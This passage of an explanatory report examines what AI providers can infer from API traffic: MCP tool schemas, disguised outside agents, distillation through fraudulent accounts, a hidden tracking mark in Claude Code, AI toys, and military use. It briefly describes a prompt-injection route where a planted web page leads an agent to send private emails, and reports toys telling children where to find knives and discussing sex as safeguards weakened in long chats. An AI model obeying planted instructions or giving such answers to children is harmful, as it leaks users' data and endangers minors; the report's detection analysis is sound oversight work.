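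The provider also sees which tools an application offers together, and the combination can change the meaning of each one. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) point out that the risk of `search_emails` depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent can read web pages and send messages, an attacker could plant instructions on a page that cause the agent to send private emails to a stranger. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are optional and nobody checks that they are true.

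The descriptions can be wrong as well. For *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them, and found mismatches in 9.93%. Most often, the description included something that the code didn't do. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather lookup also stores the city, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A provider that relied on the description would have no reason to suspect these extra actions.

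### Tools that nobody publishes

Many published tools have few users or none. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Public directories also omit many tools in daily use. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that companies' internal MCP servers get more use than public ones.

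A company has little reason to publish a tool that works only with its own payroll database, and security is a good reason to keep it private. Larkfield probably wouldn't publish `move_appointment` either, since it is useful only to Larkfield's customers. Cohere expects the unpublished tools to be concentrated in back-office work. Stein expects some of them to have higher stakes than the public ones, so he treats his findings on high-stakes tools as a lower bound. Public collections may also become less complete as AI gets better at programming. AI helped write 62% of the new servers in February 2026. Stein notes that his method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools when they need them.

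A model provider can also see private tools, because they have to appear in its traffic before its model can call them. It could apply Stein's classification to the schemas in its customers' requests and count accounts instead of downloads. The data would then include Larkfield's `move_appointment`, which is missing from all three public collections. Schemas also contain much less personal information than patients' messages, so a provider might be able to study them even where it has agreed not to read the conversations.

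## Customers with a reason to hide: disguised software and model copying

A provider that reads tool schemas relies on customers to describe their tools honestly. Most integrators do, since a misleading description would also make the model more likely to misuse the tool. But some customers would lose their access, or pay much more for it, if the provider knew who they were or what they were doing. In 2026 Anthropic acted against two such groups: subscribers who ran outside agent software on flat-rate Claude plans, and AI companies that it accused of copying Claude through thousands of false accounts.

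### Outside agents on flat-rate subscriptions

API customers pay Anthropic for every token, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for the chat service and Claude Code. By January 2026, some programmers had connected their subscriptions to other coding agents, such as the open-source OpenCode, which could run overnight. A Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the Max subscription cost $200 a month.

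Some of the outside programs imitated Claude Code to make their requests look official. In January Anthropic tightened its checks and cut them off. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the reason was that outside programs introduced bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose. Many programmers thought the real reason was cost.

In February Anthropic changed Claude Code's documentation to say that subscribers could not use their login tokens "in any other product, tool, or service". *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that programmers protested and Anthropic then said nothing was changing. The new wording may only have spelled out an old rule, since one archived version of Anthropic's terms forbids automated access unless the customer uses an API key or has explicit permission.

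In April Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover the use of outside agents such as OpenClaw, a popular tool for running agents continuously. Subscribers could still use these agents with Claude, but had to pay for that usage separately. This time Anthropic cited capacity. Its employee Boris Cherny said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. In May Anthropic partly reversed the policy, letting subscribers run outside agents on their plans again, but only by using a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*.

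Anthropic was well placed to recognise imitations of Claude Code because it writes the software. It knows how each version builds a request and can compare a suspicious session with a huge number of genuine ones. It has no such ground truth for the clinic's appointment assistant.

But recognising the program reveals very little about the application. Somebody running OpenCode could be building a game or a payroll system. Using OpenCode broke the rules only in combination with the payment plan, and users could do the same work within the rules by paying through the API. The May policy gives users less reason to disguise an outside agent, but heavy users would still save money if their requests passed for Claude Code's. Anthropic therefore still has to distinguish outside agents from Claude Code to charge for them correctly.

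### Accounts banned by mistake

Shihipar acknowledged in January that Anthropic's abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts in error, and said the company was reversing the bans. VentureBeat does not report how many accounts were affected, and it is unclear whether their owners had been using the real Claude Code or outside programs, which Anthropic had meant to block without banning the accounts.

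Even an accurate filter can ban many innocent customers if they greatly outnumber the guilty ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use Claude Code as intended and 20,000 use software that imitates it. A filter that catches 90% of the imitations and wrongly flags one genuine user in 500 would ban 18,000 people correctly and 2,000 by mistake, so one ban in ten would be wrong.

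A provider tends to find out when it has wrongly cut off paying customers, because they complain. Nobody complains about an imitation that goes undetected, so the provider knows much less about the offenders it has missed.

Google also restricted some subscribers' accounts without warning in February, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. But those subscribers had connected OpenClaw to Google's Gemini models, so Google doesn't seem to have misidentified them.

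A provider can also identify a program without knowing who is using it. The code editor Cursor offers several companies' models, including Claude. In January, staff at xAI, a rival AI company, reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor. In a memo quoted by VentureBeat, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that Cursor had said Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

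The requests themselves may have looked like any other programming in Cursor. VentureBeat reports that Cursor played a pivotal role in the discovery but doesn't explain what that role was. Cursor presumably knows which companies its users work for, so it may have told Anthropic, which then wouldn't have had to infer anything.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Model copying is harder to recognise than a program, because Anthropic has no original to compare the traffic with. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese AI company that wanted to distil Claude would have two reasons to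 hide.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Evidence that Anthropic cites for the company's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
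| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its product roadmap |

A single request could look harmless. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw repeatedly, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. A company that sells a reporting tool might write the same instructions. Anthropic says the purpose became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability.

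Repetition alone isn't suspicious, since Larkfield's system prompt also reaches the provider thousands of times. But Larkfield has no reason to spread its requests over hundreds of seemingly unrelated accounts.

The accounts may not have been especially busy, either. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. For comparison, Axios estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, and that a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

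Each account was probably busier than this while active, since new accounts replace those that Anthropic bans. If each lasted a week, it would have averaged about 165 exchanges a day. A heavy human user could also reach that number, so an analyst looking at one account at a time could easily miss the campaign.

### What linked the accounts, and what revealed the purpose

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. These signs are good evidence that one organisation controlled the accounts, but weaker evidence of why it wanted the answers.

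The difference matters because the companies reached Claude through commercial resellers. Anthropic found that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A reseller that paid for all its accounts with a few cards and spread requests across those accounts would produce the same signs even if all its customers were ordinary programmers. The mixing also makes the totals harder to interpret, because Anthropic must have separated the AI companies' requests from everybody else's before counting them but doesn't explain how.

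Analysts have to infer the purpose mainly from the content of the requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such text is useful for teaching another model to reason. A tutoring product might also use it, but few other products would. In other prompts, DeepSeek asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek "likely" wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

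DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Anthropic interprets this as using Claude as a reward model, which supplies scores while another model learns by trial and error. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that such a live training run is extremely unlikely because the access was spread over so many accounts. He writes that DeepSeek seems to have been experimenting with grading criteria. Many companies also use one model to grade another for ordinary quality control, so grading prompts alone would be weak evidence of copying.

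Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts. It hasn't published their error rates or said how many suspicious accounts turned out to be innocent. A university group generating practice problems for a small research model could send very similar prompts. Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign, and says that academics used to worry about breaking providers' terms but that no one had taken action against smaller model builders.

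### Naming the companies

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence". It used IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. The link to named employees is probably the strongest evidence, although Anthropic doesn't specify which metadata provided it.

It also shows that a provider that suspects abuse can examine an account much more closely than Anthropic's researchers could in the tool-call study.

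Tracing an account to an employee doesn't show who in the company knew about the work. Lambert thinks a small team at DeepSeek was very likely responsible, without the knowledge of much of the wider training organisation.

Anthropic relied partly on timing in the MiniMax case. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests copying, because an integrator would normally test a new model before moving half of a working product to it. But some honest customers also switch on the first day, and AI companies release models so often that a match with a roadmap could be a coincidence.

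None of this is direct evidence of the training, which would have taken place on the companies' own computers. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the report to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the report contains totals and descriptions rather than records, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. OpenAI provided some support earlier that month, though it also competes with DeepSeek. It told US lawmakers that it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to MEXC's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms*. A lawsuit might have tested the evidence, but Anthropic had announced none by the day after the report, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools* (2026).

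In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, Liu notes that CNN asked all three companies for comment. Lichtenberg's article in Fortune included no response from any of them. Much of the public reaction mocked Anthropic, which had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it is irrelevant to whether Anthropic identified the right companies.

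China's Ministry of Commerce gave a more substantial reply to a later accusation. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). The ministry answered that such accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between the releases of US and Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* provides a translation.

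The timing argument somewhat weakens a claim that a company copied one particular new model. It does less to weaken a claim of distillation in general, because a company could train on earlier models' answers or, as Anthropic alleges MiniMax did, start collecting a new model's answers within a day.

API traffic contains little evidence of how much the copying helped. Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges total 150–400 billion tokens. One training dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. The quantity was therefore substantial, but Lambert points out that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse.

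If Anthropic's later accusation is right, the practice continued after the February report. Anthropic had tightened verification for the account types that people most often abused, including those for education and start-ups, yet the alleged Alibaba campaign began two months later. A provider can ban an account more easily than it can keep out the organisation behind it, which may return under another name, as one banned toy maker may have done.

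### The hidden mark in Claude Code

Anthropic had also been looking for resellers and distillers less openly. At the end of June 2026, independent developers reported that Claude Code was secretly marking some users' requests. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777. The developer Thereallo (2026) published an analysis of the code on 30 June.

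The check applied to users who had set Claude Code to send its requests through another server instead of directly to Anthropic. Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, and whether the server's address was Chinese or linked to a Chinese AI lab. It encoded the results in the system prompt by slightly changing the date format and the apostrophe in "Today's date is". A person reading the prompt would see an ordinary date, but Anthropic could decode the results. The check had been in the program since a version released on 2 April, whose release notes didn't mention it.

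This goes beyond inference from API traffic. Anthropic is both the model provider and the integrator for Claude Code, so it could collect facts from the user's computer that a request wouldn't normally contain. A reseller's server may hide the user's location, but it normally passes on the prompt text, including the mark.

The mark was still weak evidence of wrongdoing. Schmalbach points out in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the other server might be a corporate gateway. An engineer in Shanghai whose European employer sent all its AI traffic through such a gateway could trigger the time-zone mark. In that case, the mark might reveal a breach of Anthropic's regional restrictions, but not an attempt to copy Claude.

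Shihipar confirmed that the check existed and called it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said that Anthropic had since introduced stronger measures, and he promised to remove the check in the next day's release. 屠 (2026) noted in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, a Chinese report compiled for the developer site CSDN, that Anthropic hadn't disputed the technical findings or explained its earlier silence.

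A week later Anthropic had still not published a detailed account, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026). Users therefore had no official figures for how many requests carried the mark, or explanation of what Anthropic did with them. The code was already in use in April, before the 12 June US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which Malwarebytes suggested might have prompted the check.

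The secrecy probably did more damage than the mark itself, which contained little information. A billing country can be just as revealing as a time zone. But Claude Code can read files and run commands on a user's computer, so its users have to trust that it does nothing they don't know about. An app that sends its name to OpenRouter also identifies itself, but its developer chooses to do so and can see what the header contains. A public description of Anthropic's check would have warned the people it was meant to find, but the company could have told users that Claude Code looks for signs of unauthorised resale without explaining how.

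Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Alibaba soon banned its employees from using Anthropic's tools, effective 10 July, and put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software. The ban suggests that some of Alibaba's staff had been using Claude Code, perhaps for ordinary programming, even though Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies. Their requests could have shown many of the same signs of Alibaba's involvement as requests from a distillation campaign. To count 28.8 million exchanges as copying, Anthropic had to distinguish Alibaba engineers fixing bugs from those collecting training data, which it couldn't do just by knowing that both worked for Alibaba.

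## AI toys: a use that outsiders found first

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, seems to have hidden little about its product. It sold Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could switch to other companies' models through a web interface. Even so, the public learned how badly Kumma could behave from a consumer group that bought one and talked to it. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only afterwards.

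The group was the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's tests of AI toys. The researchers bought four, but one couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, a small robot called Miko 3, and Kumma. The researchers asked each of the three about dangerous objects, drugs and sex, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

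The toy rocket and robot mostly changed the subject or told the researchers to ask a grown-up. Kumma, on its default model, told them where to find knives, pills and matches. In the longer conversations, it discussed sex in graphic detail and brought up sexual topics the researchers hadn't mentioned. A few months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

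In one of the best-known findings, Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI would have had no record of that conversation, because a model provider sees only the part of a product's traffic that goes to its own models.

### What OpenAI knew

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in products for children. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also said it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations.

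The report came out on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to the December article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, which added that nobody had disclosed the terms of the suspension. An OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman (2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*) that FoloToy had violated the company's policies and that "we monitor and enforce them".

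OpenAI didn't say in these statements whether its monitoring had flagged Kumma before PIRG did. The timing suggests that it hadn't, or that nobody had acted on the flag. OpenAI was also under criticism, so it would have had good reason to mention that its own systems had caught the problem first, if they had.

But OpenAI may also have known that FoloToy made toys and seen nothing wrong with that. Its rules on this are unclear. It told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, and the toy company Mattel, which has a partnership with OpenAI, told Axios that OpenAI's developer interface supports only people aged 13 and older. Yet Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI allowed several children's toymakers to use its models in March 2026. If OpenAI accepts toys as long as they behave well, it would have had to notice what Kumma was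 telling people as well as recognise that it was a toy.

Google's terms forbid developers from using its models in services directed at people under 18. But Murray and colleagues found a Google case study that seems to imply Gemini helps provide the guardrails for Miko's robots. Miko markets one of these robots, the Miko 3, for ages 5 to 10. Perhaps Miko has a separate agreement with Google. Either way, Google didn't need to infer this application from API traffic, because it had published the case study itself.

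### PIRG applies for access

For a second report, published in March 2026, PIRG applied to five companies for developer access, then tried to build a chatbot that behaved like a teddy bear for children. Landymore reports that PIRG succeeded on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story, identifies the three platforms and gives more detail on the companies' rules.

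| Company | Questions about the product at sign-up | Simulated bear | Rule on minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None of substance | Yes | Developers must keep minors safe |
| Google | None of substance | Yes | No services directed at under-18s |
| Anthropic | Intended use, and whether it was for minors | Yes | Developers must add age-appropriate safeguards |
| Meta | None of substance | No | No under-13s on its own chatbot |
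| xAI | None of substance | No | No under-13s under its consumer terms, but no such line in its business terms |

Some companies asked only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card, which don't show what the customer plans to build.

Anthropic's question didn't stop PIRG from building the bear, and may not have been meant to, since Anthropic lets developers serve minors under certain conditions. Organisations have to agree to extra guidelines on products for under-18s, but NBC found that developers who described themselves as "individuals" never saw them. A toymaker could therefore miss or avoid the guidelines by signing up as an individual.

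In response to the report, OpenAI said that it has strict policies, takes action against developers who break them, and runs classifiers "to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors". Anthropic's spokesperson said that developers must use age-appropriate guardrails and tell users that the product runs on AI. Google and xAI didn't reply to NBC.

The experiment is good evidence that a toymaker could get started without anyone checking, but much weaker evidence about what happens later, because PIRG's bear had no customers and presumably very little traffic. A provider might reasonably wait until a product grows before looking at it closely. PIRG could have tested this by running the bear for a few months, with adults playing the children, and recording when each provider got in touch.

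R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of the customers who have declared plans for a children's product. Park (2026), PIRG's president, objected in an email to supporters that AI companies were leaving child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about". Stricter identity checks would only partly answer that complaint. From a passport or a company registration number, the provider can learn who is responsible for an account and make it harder for a banned customer to return. But Larkfield could prove its identity without anyone learning that it makes software for clinics.

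### FoloToy and GPT-5.1

FoloToy briefly stopped selling Kumma after the suspension. By December the bear was on sale again, and in PIRG's retest it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. In March FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

Both statements could be true. PIRG's sign-up test suggests that FoloToy could easily have opened a new account under another name. OpenAI would then be right that it had closed the account it knew about. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller, and its requests would then have reached OpenAI under the reseller's account.

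The claim could also be false. Toymakers have an incentive to name a famous model, and they aren't always careful about it. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, but some of the sellers misspelled the models' names or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's. Landymore also mentions that FoloToy might have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ban has no effect on those, because the requests never go to OpenAI. But GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model, so FoloToy's label would still be wrong.

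A Kumma owner can't easily tell which explanation is right. Asking the bear won't settle it, because the toymaker can instruct any model to call itself GPT-5.1. Recording the bear's internet traffic would help only if the bear contacts OpenAI directly. If it contacts FoloToy's server first, the owner can't see where the server sends the request.

OpenAI and PIRG could probably have settled much of this together. A PIRG researcher could say a long, meaningless sentence to the bear at an agreed time, and OpenAI could search that minute's requests for it. A match would identify the account, even if it was registered under another name. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because FoloToy might be using a reseller that runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, or the bear might have transcribed the sentence incorrectly. The search would also raise fewer privacy problems than most, because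 the researcher would have consented to it.

### Kumma in the telemetry

Suppose Kumma's system prompt began "You are Kumma, a cheerful teddy bear who loves to chat" (an invented example). That would be strong evidence of a friendly character, probably one for children, but a bedtime-story website or a video game might use almost the same prompt. The model can generate the dialogue without being told that it will be played through a speaker inside a stuffed animal, so FoloToy had no reason to include that detail.

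The child's age might be missing too. PIRG's researchers could set the user's age to 5 on Curio's rocket and Miko 3, so those companies had an age they could pass on to the model. Kumma had no age setting, and FoloToy didn't give a recommended age range.

Many of Kumma's worst answers would also look harmless on their own. When a researcher asked where to find knives in the house, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block. That answer is harmful when given to a child but would be fine for an adult, so a classifier that searches for harmful text would probably not flag it.

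The sexual conversations were more likely to be flagged. But the people asking the questions were adults, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. A classifier might have labeled these conversations as an adult using a chatbot for erotic roleplay.

Speech recognition can make the record even more misleading. When one of PIRG's researchers said "Hey Miko, dance", Miko 3 heard "CS GO Dance" and talked about Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that when a BBC reporter asked a plush bunny to define "sexual", it replied that it couldn't help with killing her. If a toy turns speech into text before it contacts the model, the model provider receives the mistaken text, and its records would seem to show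 a teenage gamer or an adult in crisis.

Still, Kumma's answers hinted that it was meant for children. After describing where to find knives, it added that it was important to ask an adult for help. Models seldom say this to adults, so Kumma's instructions had probably mentioned children. An OpenAI employee who read ten of its conversations would very likely have recognised a children's companion, and perhaps guessed that it was a toy. It would have been harder to know which account to read.

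### Fifty toys among 100,000 accounts

Suppose that a provider has 100,000 accounts and that 50 of them belong to toymakers. It builds a classifier that catches 90% of the toys and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The classifier finds 45 of the 50 toys. It also flags 1% of the other 99,950 accounts, which is about 1,000. So only 45 of the roughly 1,045 flagged accounts, or 4%, are toys.

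The result depends heavily on the number of toys. Fifty may be about right for one American provider. PIRG found more than 20 toys that claimed to use OpenAI, and campaigners counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). But Murray and colleagues mention over 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. If 500 of the 100,000 accounts were toys, 31% of the flags would be correct.

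Even 4% is useful if a person checks the flags. At ten minutes per account, one employee could review all 1,045 in about a month and find 45 toys. The flags would be a poor basis for automatic bans, because 24 of every 25 banned customers would be innocent.

Looking at more requests from each account would greatly improve the provider's odds if the classifier's mistakes on separate requests were independent. Requiring two flags instead of one would then leave about 40 toys and only 10 other accounts, so 80% of the flagged accounts would be toys.

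A classifier's mistakes on an account aren't independent, because the account's requests usually all have the same system prompt. For example, a website that writes bedtime stories for parents to read aloud might use a prompt that begins "You are Barnaby, a bear who lives in the woods". If that sentence causes the classifier to flag one request as coming from a toy, it will probably cause the same mistake on the next 10,000. The provider would then have 10,000 flags but hardly more evidence than it had after the first. It would need evidence that doesn't come from the prompt, such as the way the users talk, errors typical of speech recognition, or the company's website.

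Another source of new evidence is the customer. Suppose the provider asks at sign-up whether children will use the product, and 2,000 accounts answer yes. They include 40 of the 50 toymakers, along with tutoring apps, games and story websites. The other ten toymakers answer no. Running the same classifier on each group gives:

| Group | Accounts | Toys | Flags | Toys among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
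| No question asked | 100,000 | 50 | 1,045 | 45 (4%) |
| Answered yes | 2,000 | 40 | 56 | 36 (64%) |
| Answered no | 98,000 | 10 | 989 | 9 (0.9%) |

With the same classifier, far more of the flags are right because the question has raised the base rate from one toy in 2,000 accounts to one in 50.

The 64% is probably too optimistic, since the products the classifier is most likely to mistake for toys, like Barnaby's, are also the ones whose makers would answer yes. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of these instead of 1%, only about 16% of the flags would be toys, which is still almost four times the earlier share. The provider might not need the classifier for this group, because it could ask the 2,000 customers for their product's name and a link to it. That would also give it a list like the one Cross wanted. Buying all 50 toys at Kumma's price would cost about $5,000, less than most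 companies would spend building a classifier.

The question makes toymakers who answer no harder to find, because fewer than one in 100 flags in the group that answers no is right. How many toymakers answer no will depend on what happens to those who answer yes. Under Anthropic's rules, an honest toymaker has to accept some extra conditions. Under Google's, it would presumably lose access, so a similar question from Google would mostly identify toymakers who hadn't read the terms.

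### The view from the shop

PIRG found similar failures a year later. Two of the seven toys tested for its 2026 report, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda also gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house. As with Kumma, the safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

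Amazon removed many AI toys from its website and now requires brands to get approval before selling them, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). A retailer can recognise a toy much more easily than a model provider can, because the seller has to describe the product to attract buyers, usually with a photograph and often with an age range. Amazon doesn't have the toy's conversations, but it can order one and talk to it, as PIRG did. But the advocacy group Fairplay, which had campaigned for the removal, told Giella that a few AI toys had "slipped through the cracks".

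KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* says a California law will soon ban the sale of these toys for four years. Laws like this one, and retailers' own bans, could also make toymakers less open. A company that can't sell a talking bear for children might sell the same bear as a novelty for adults and write the system prompt to match. Amazon still sells AI companions that their makers market to adults.

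The BBC's reporter had the bunny, which sells online in the UK for £75, but the BBC couldn't find out who made it, even after asking the website that sold it, people in the industry, and companies that it thought might be the maker. Some model provider may well have had the maker's account and billing details without knowing that this customer sold a toy.

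## Claude in military systems: when another company stands in between

Anthropic knew that the US military was the customer and had written rules for the Pentagon's use of Claude. But it couldn't see the requests, because the model ran on systems that other organisations controlled.

The main company between Anthropic and the Pentagon was Palantir, which makes data-analysis software and has large Pentagon contracts. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* (Mathews, 2026) describes Palantir as the Pentagon's main channel for Claude and quotes Karp as saying, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was available for classified work through Palantir's platform and Amazon's Top Secret Cloud. Palantir was therefore the integrator, the Pentagon was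 the deployer, and Amazon ran at least some of the computers.

### A question about a raid

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Two unnamed sources said the military used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*. Axios couldn't confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

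Albergotti reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but argues that it "played no meaningful role" because the technology isn't good enough yet. Language models usually make up only 10–20% of a customised Palantir application, according to the same article. That percentage doesn't show how much depended on Claude, since a small component can still write the only summary a commander reads.

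Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official says an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the raid had involved Claude. Albergotti writes that the exchange took place at a regular check-in between the two companies, and that the Palantir executive then reported it to the Pentagon. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, publicly alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon about such an inquiry.

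Anthropic called Albergotti's account of the exchange false. It said it hadn't discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Given that exception, both sides could be describing the same conversation. An Anthropic executive might have asked whether Claude had worked properly during the raid and considered the question technical, while the Palantir executive took it as a complaint.

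Court documents support parts of each account. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a declaration in which Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, law, morality, or something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

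Anthropic also sued in a second court, the D.C. Circuit, where it suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But Anthropic submitted news reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in capturing Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic may not agree with everything in those reports, so submitting them isn't an admission.

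The documents come close to official confirmation that a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Accounts still differ on whether Anthropic asked about the Maduro raid, and Claude's exact role is unknown.

### What Anthropic could see

If Anthropic did ask whether the raid had involved Claude, it probably didn't know. Yet a source familiar with its discussions told Axios that the company was confident the military had followed its usage policy in all cases. A spokesperson said Anthropic worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance.

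That confidence can't have come from watching the traffic. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts and has no direct visibility into how the Pentagon uses Claude. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. In its commercial models, by contrast, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

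Anthropic's interests had changed between the two statements. In February, the company benefited from suggesting that its rules were working. In court, it had to show that it couldn't sabotage a military operation, so having less access helped its case. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by April the company was telling the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility, technical control or "kill switch" after deployment. Much of the evidence about access comes from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector. The declaration is still credible because the government, which controlled the systems and had strong reason to contradict it, offered no evidence against it.

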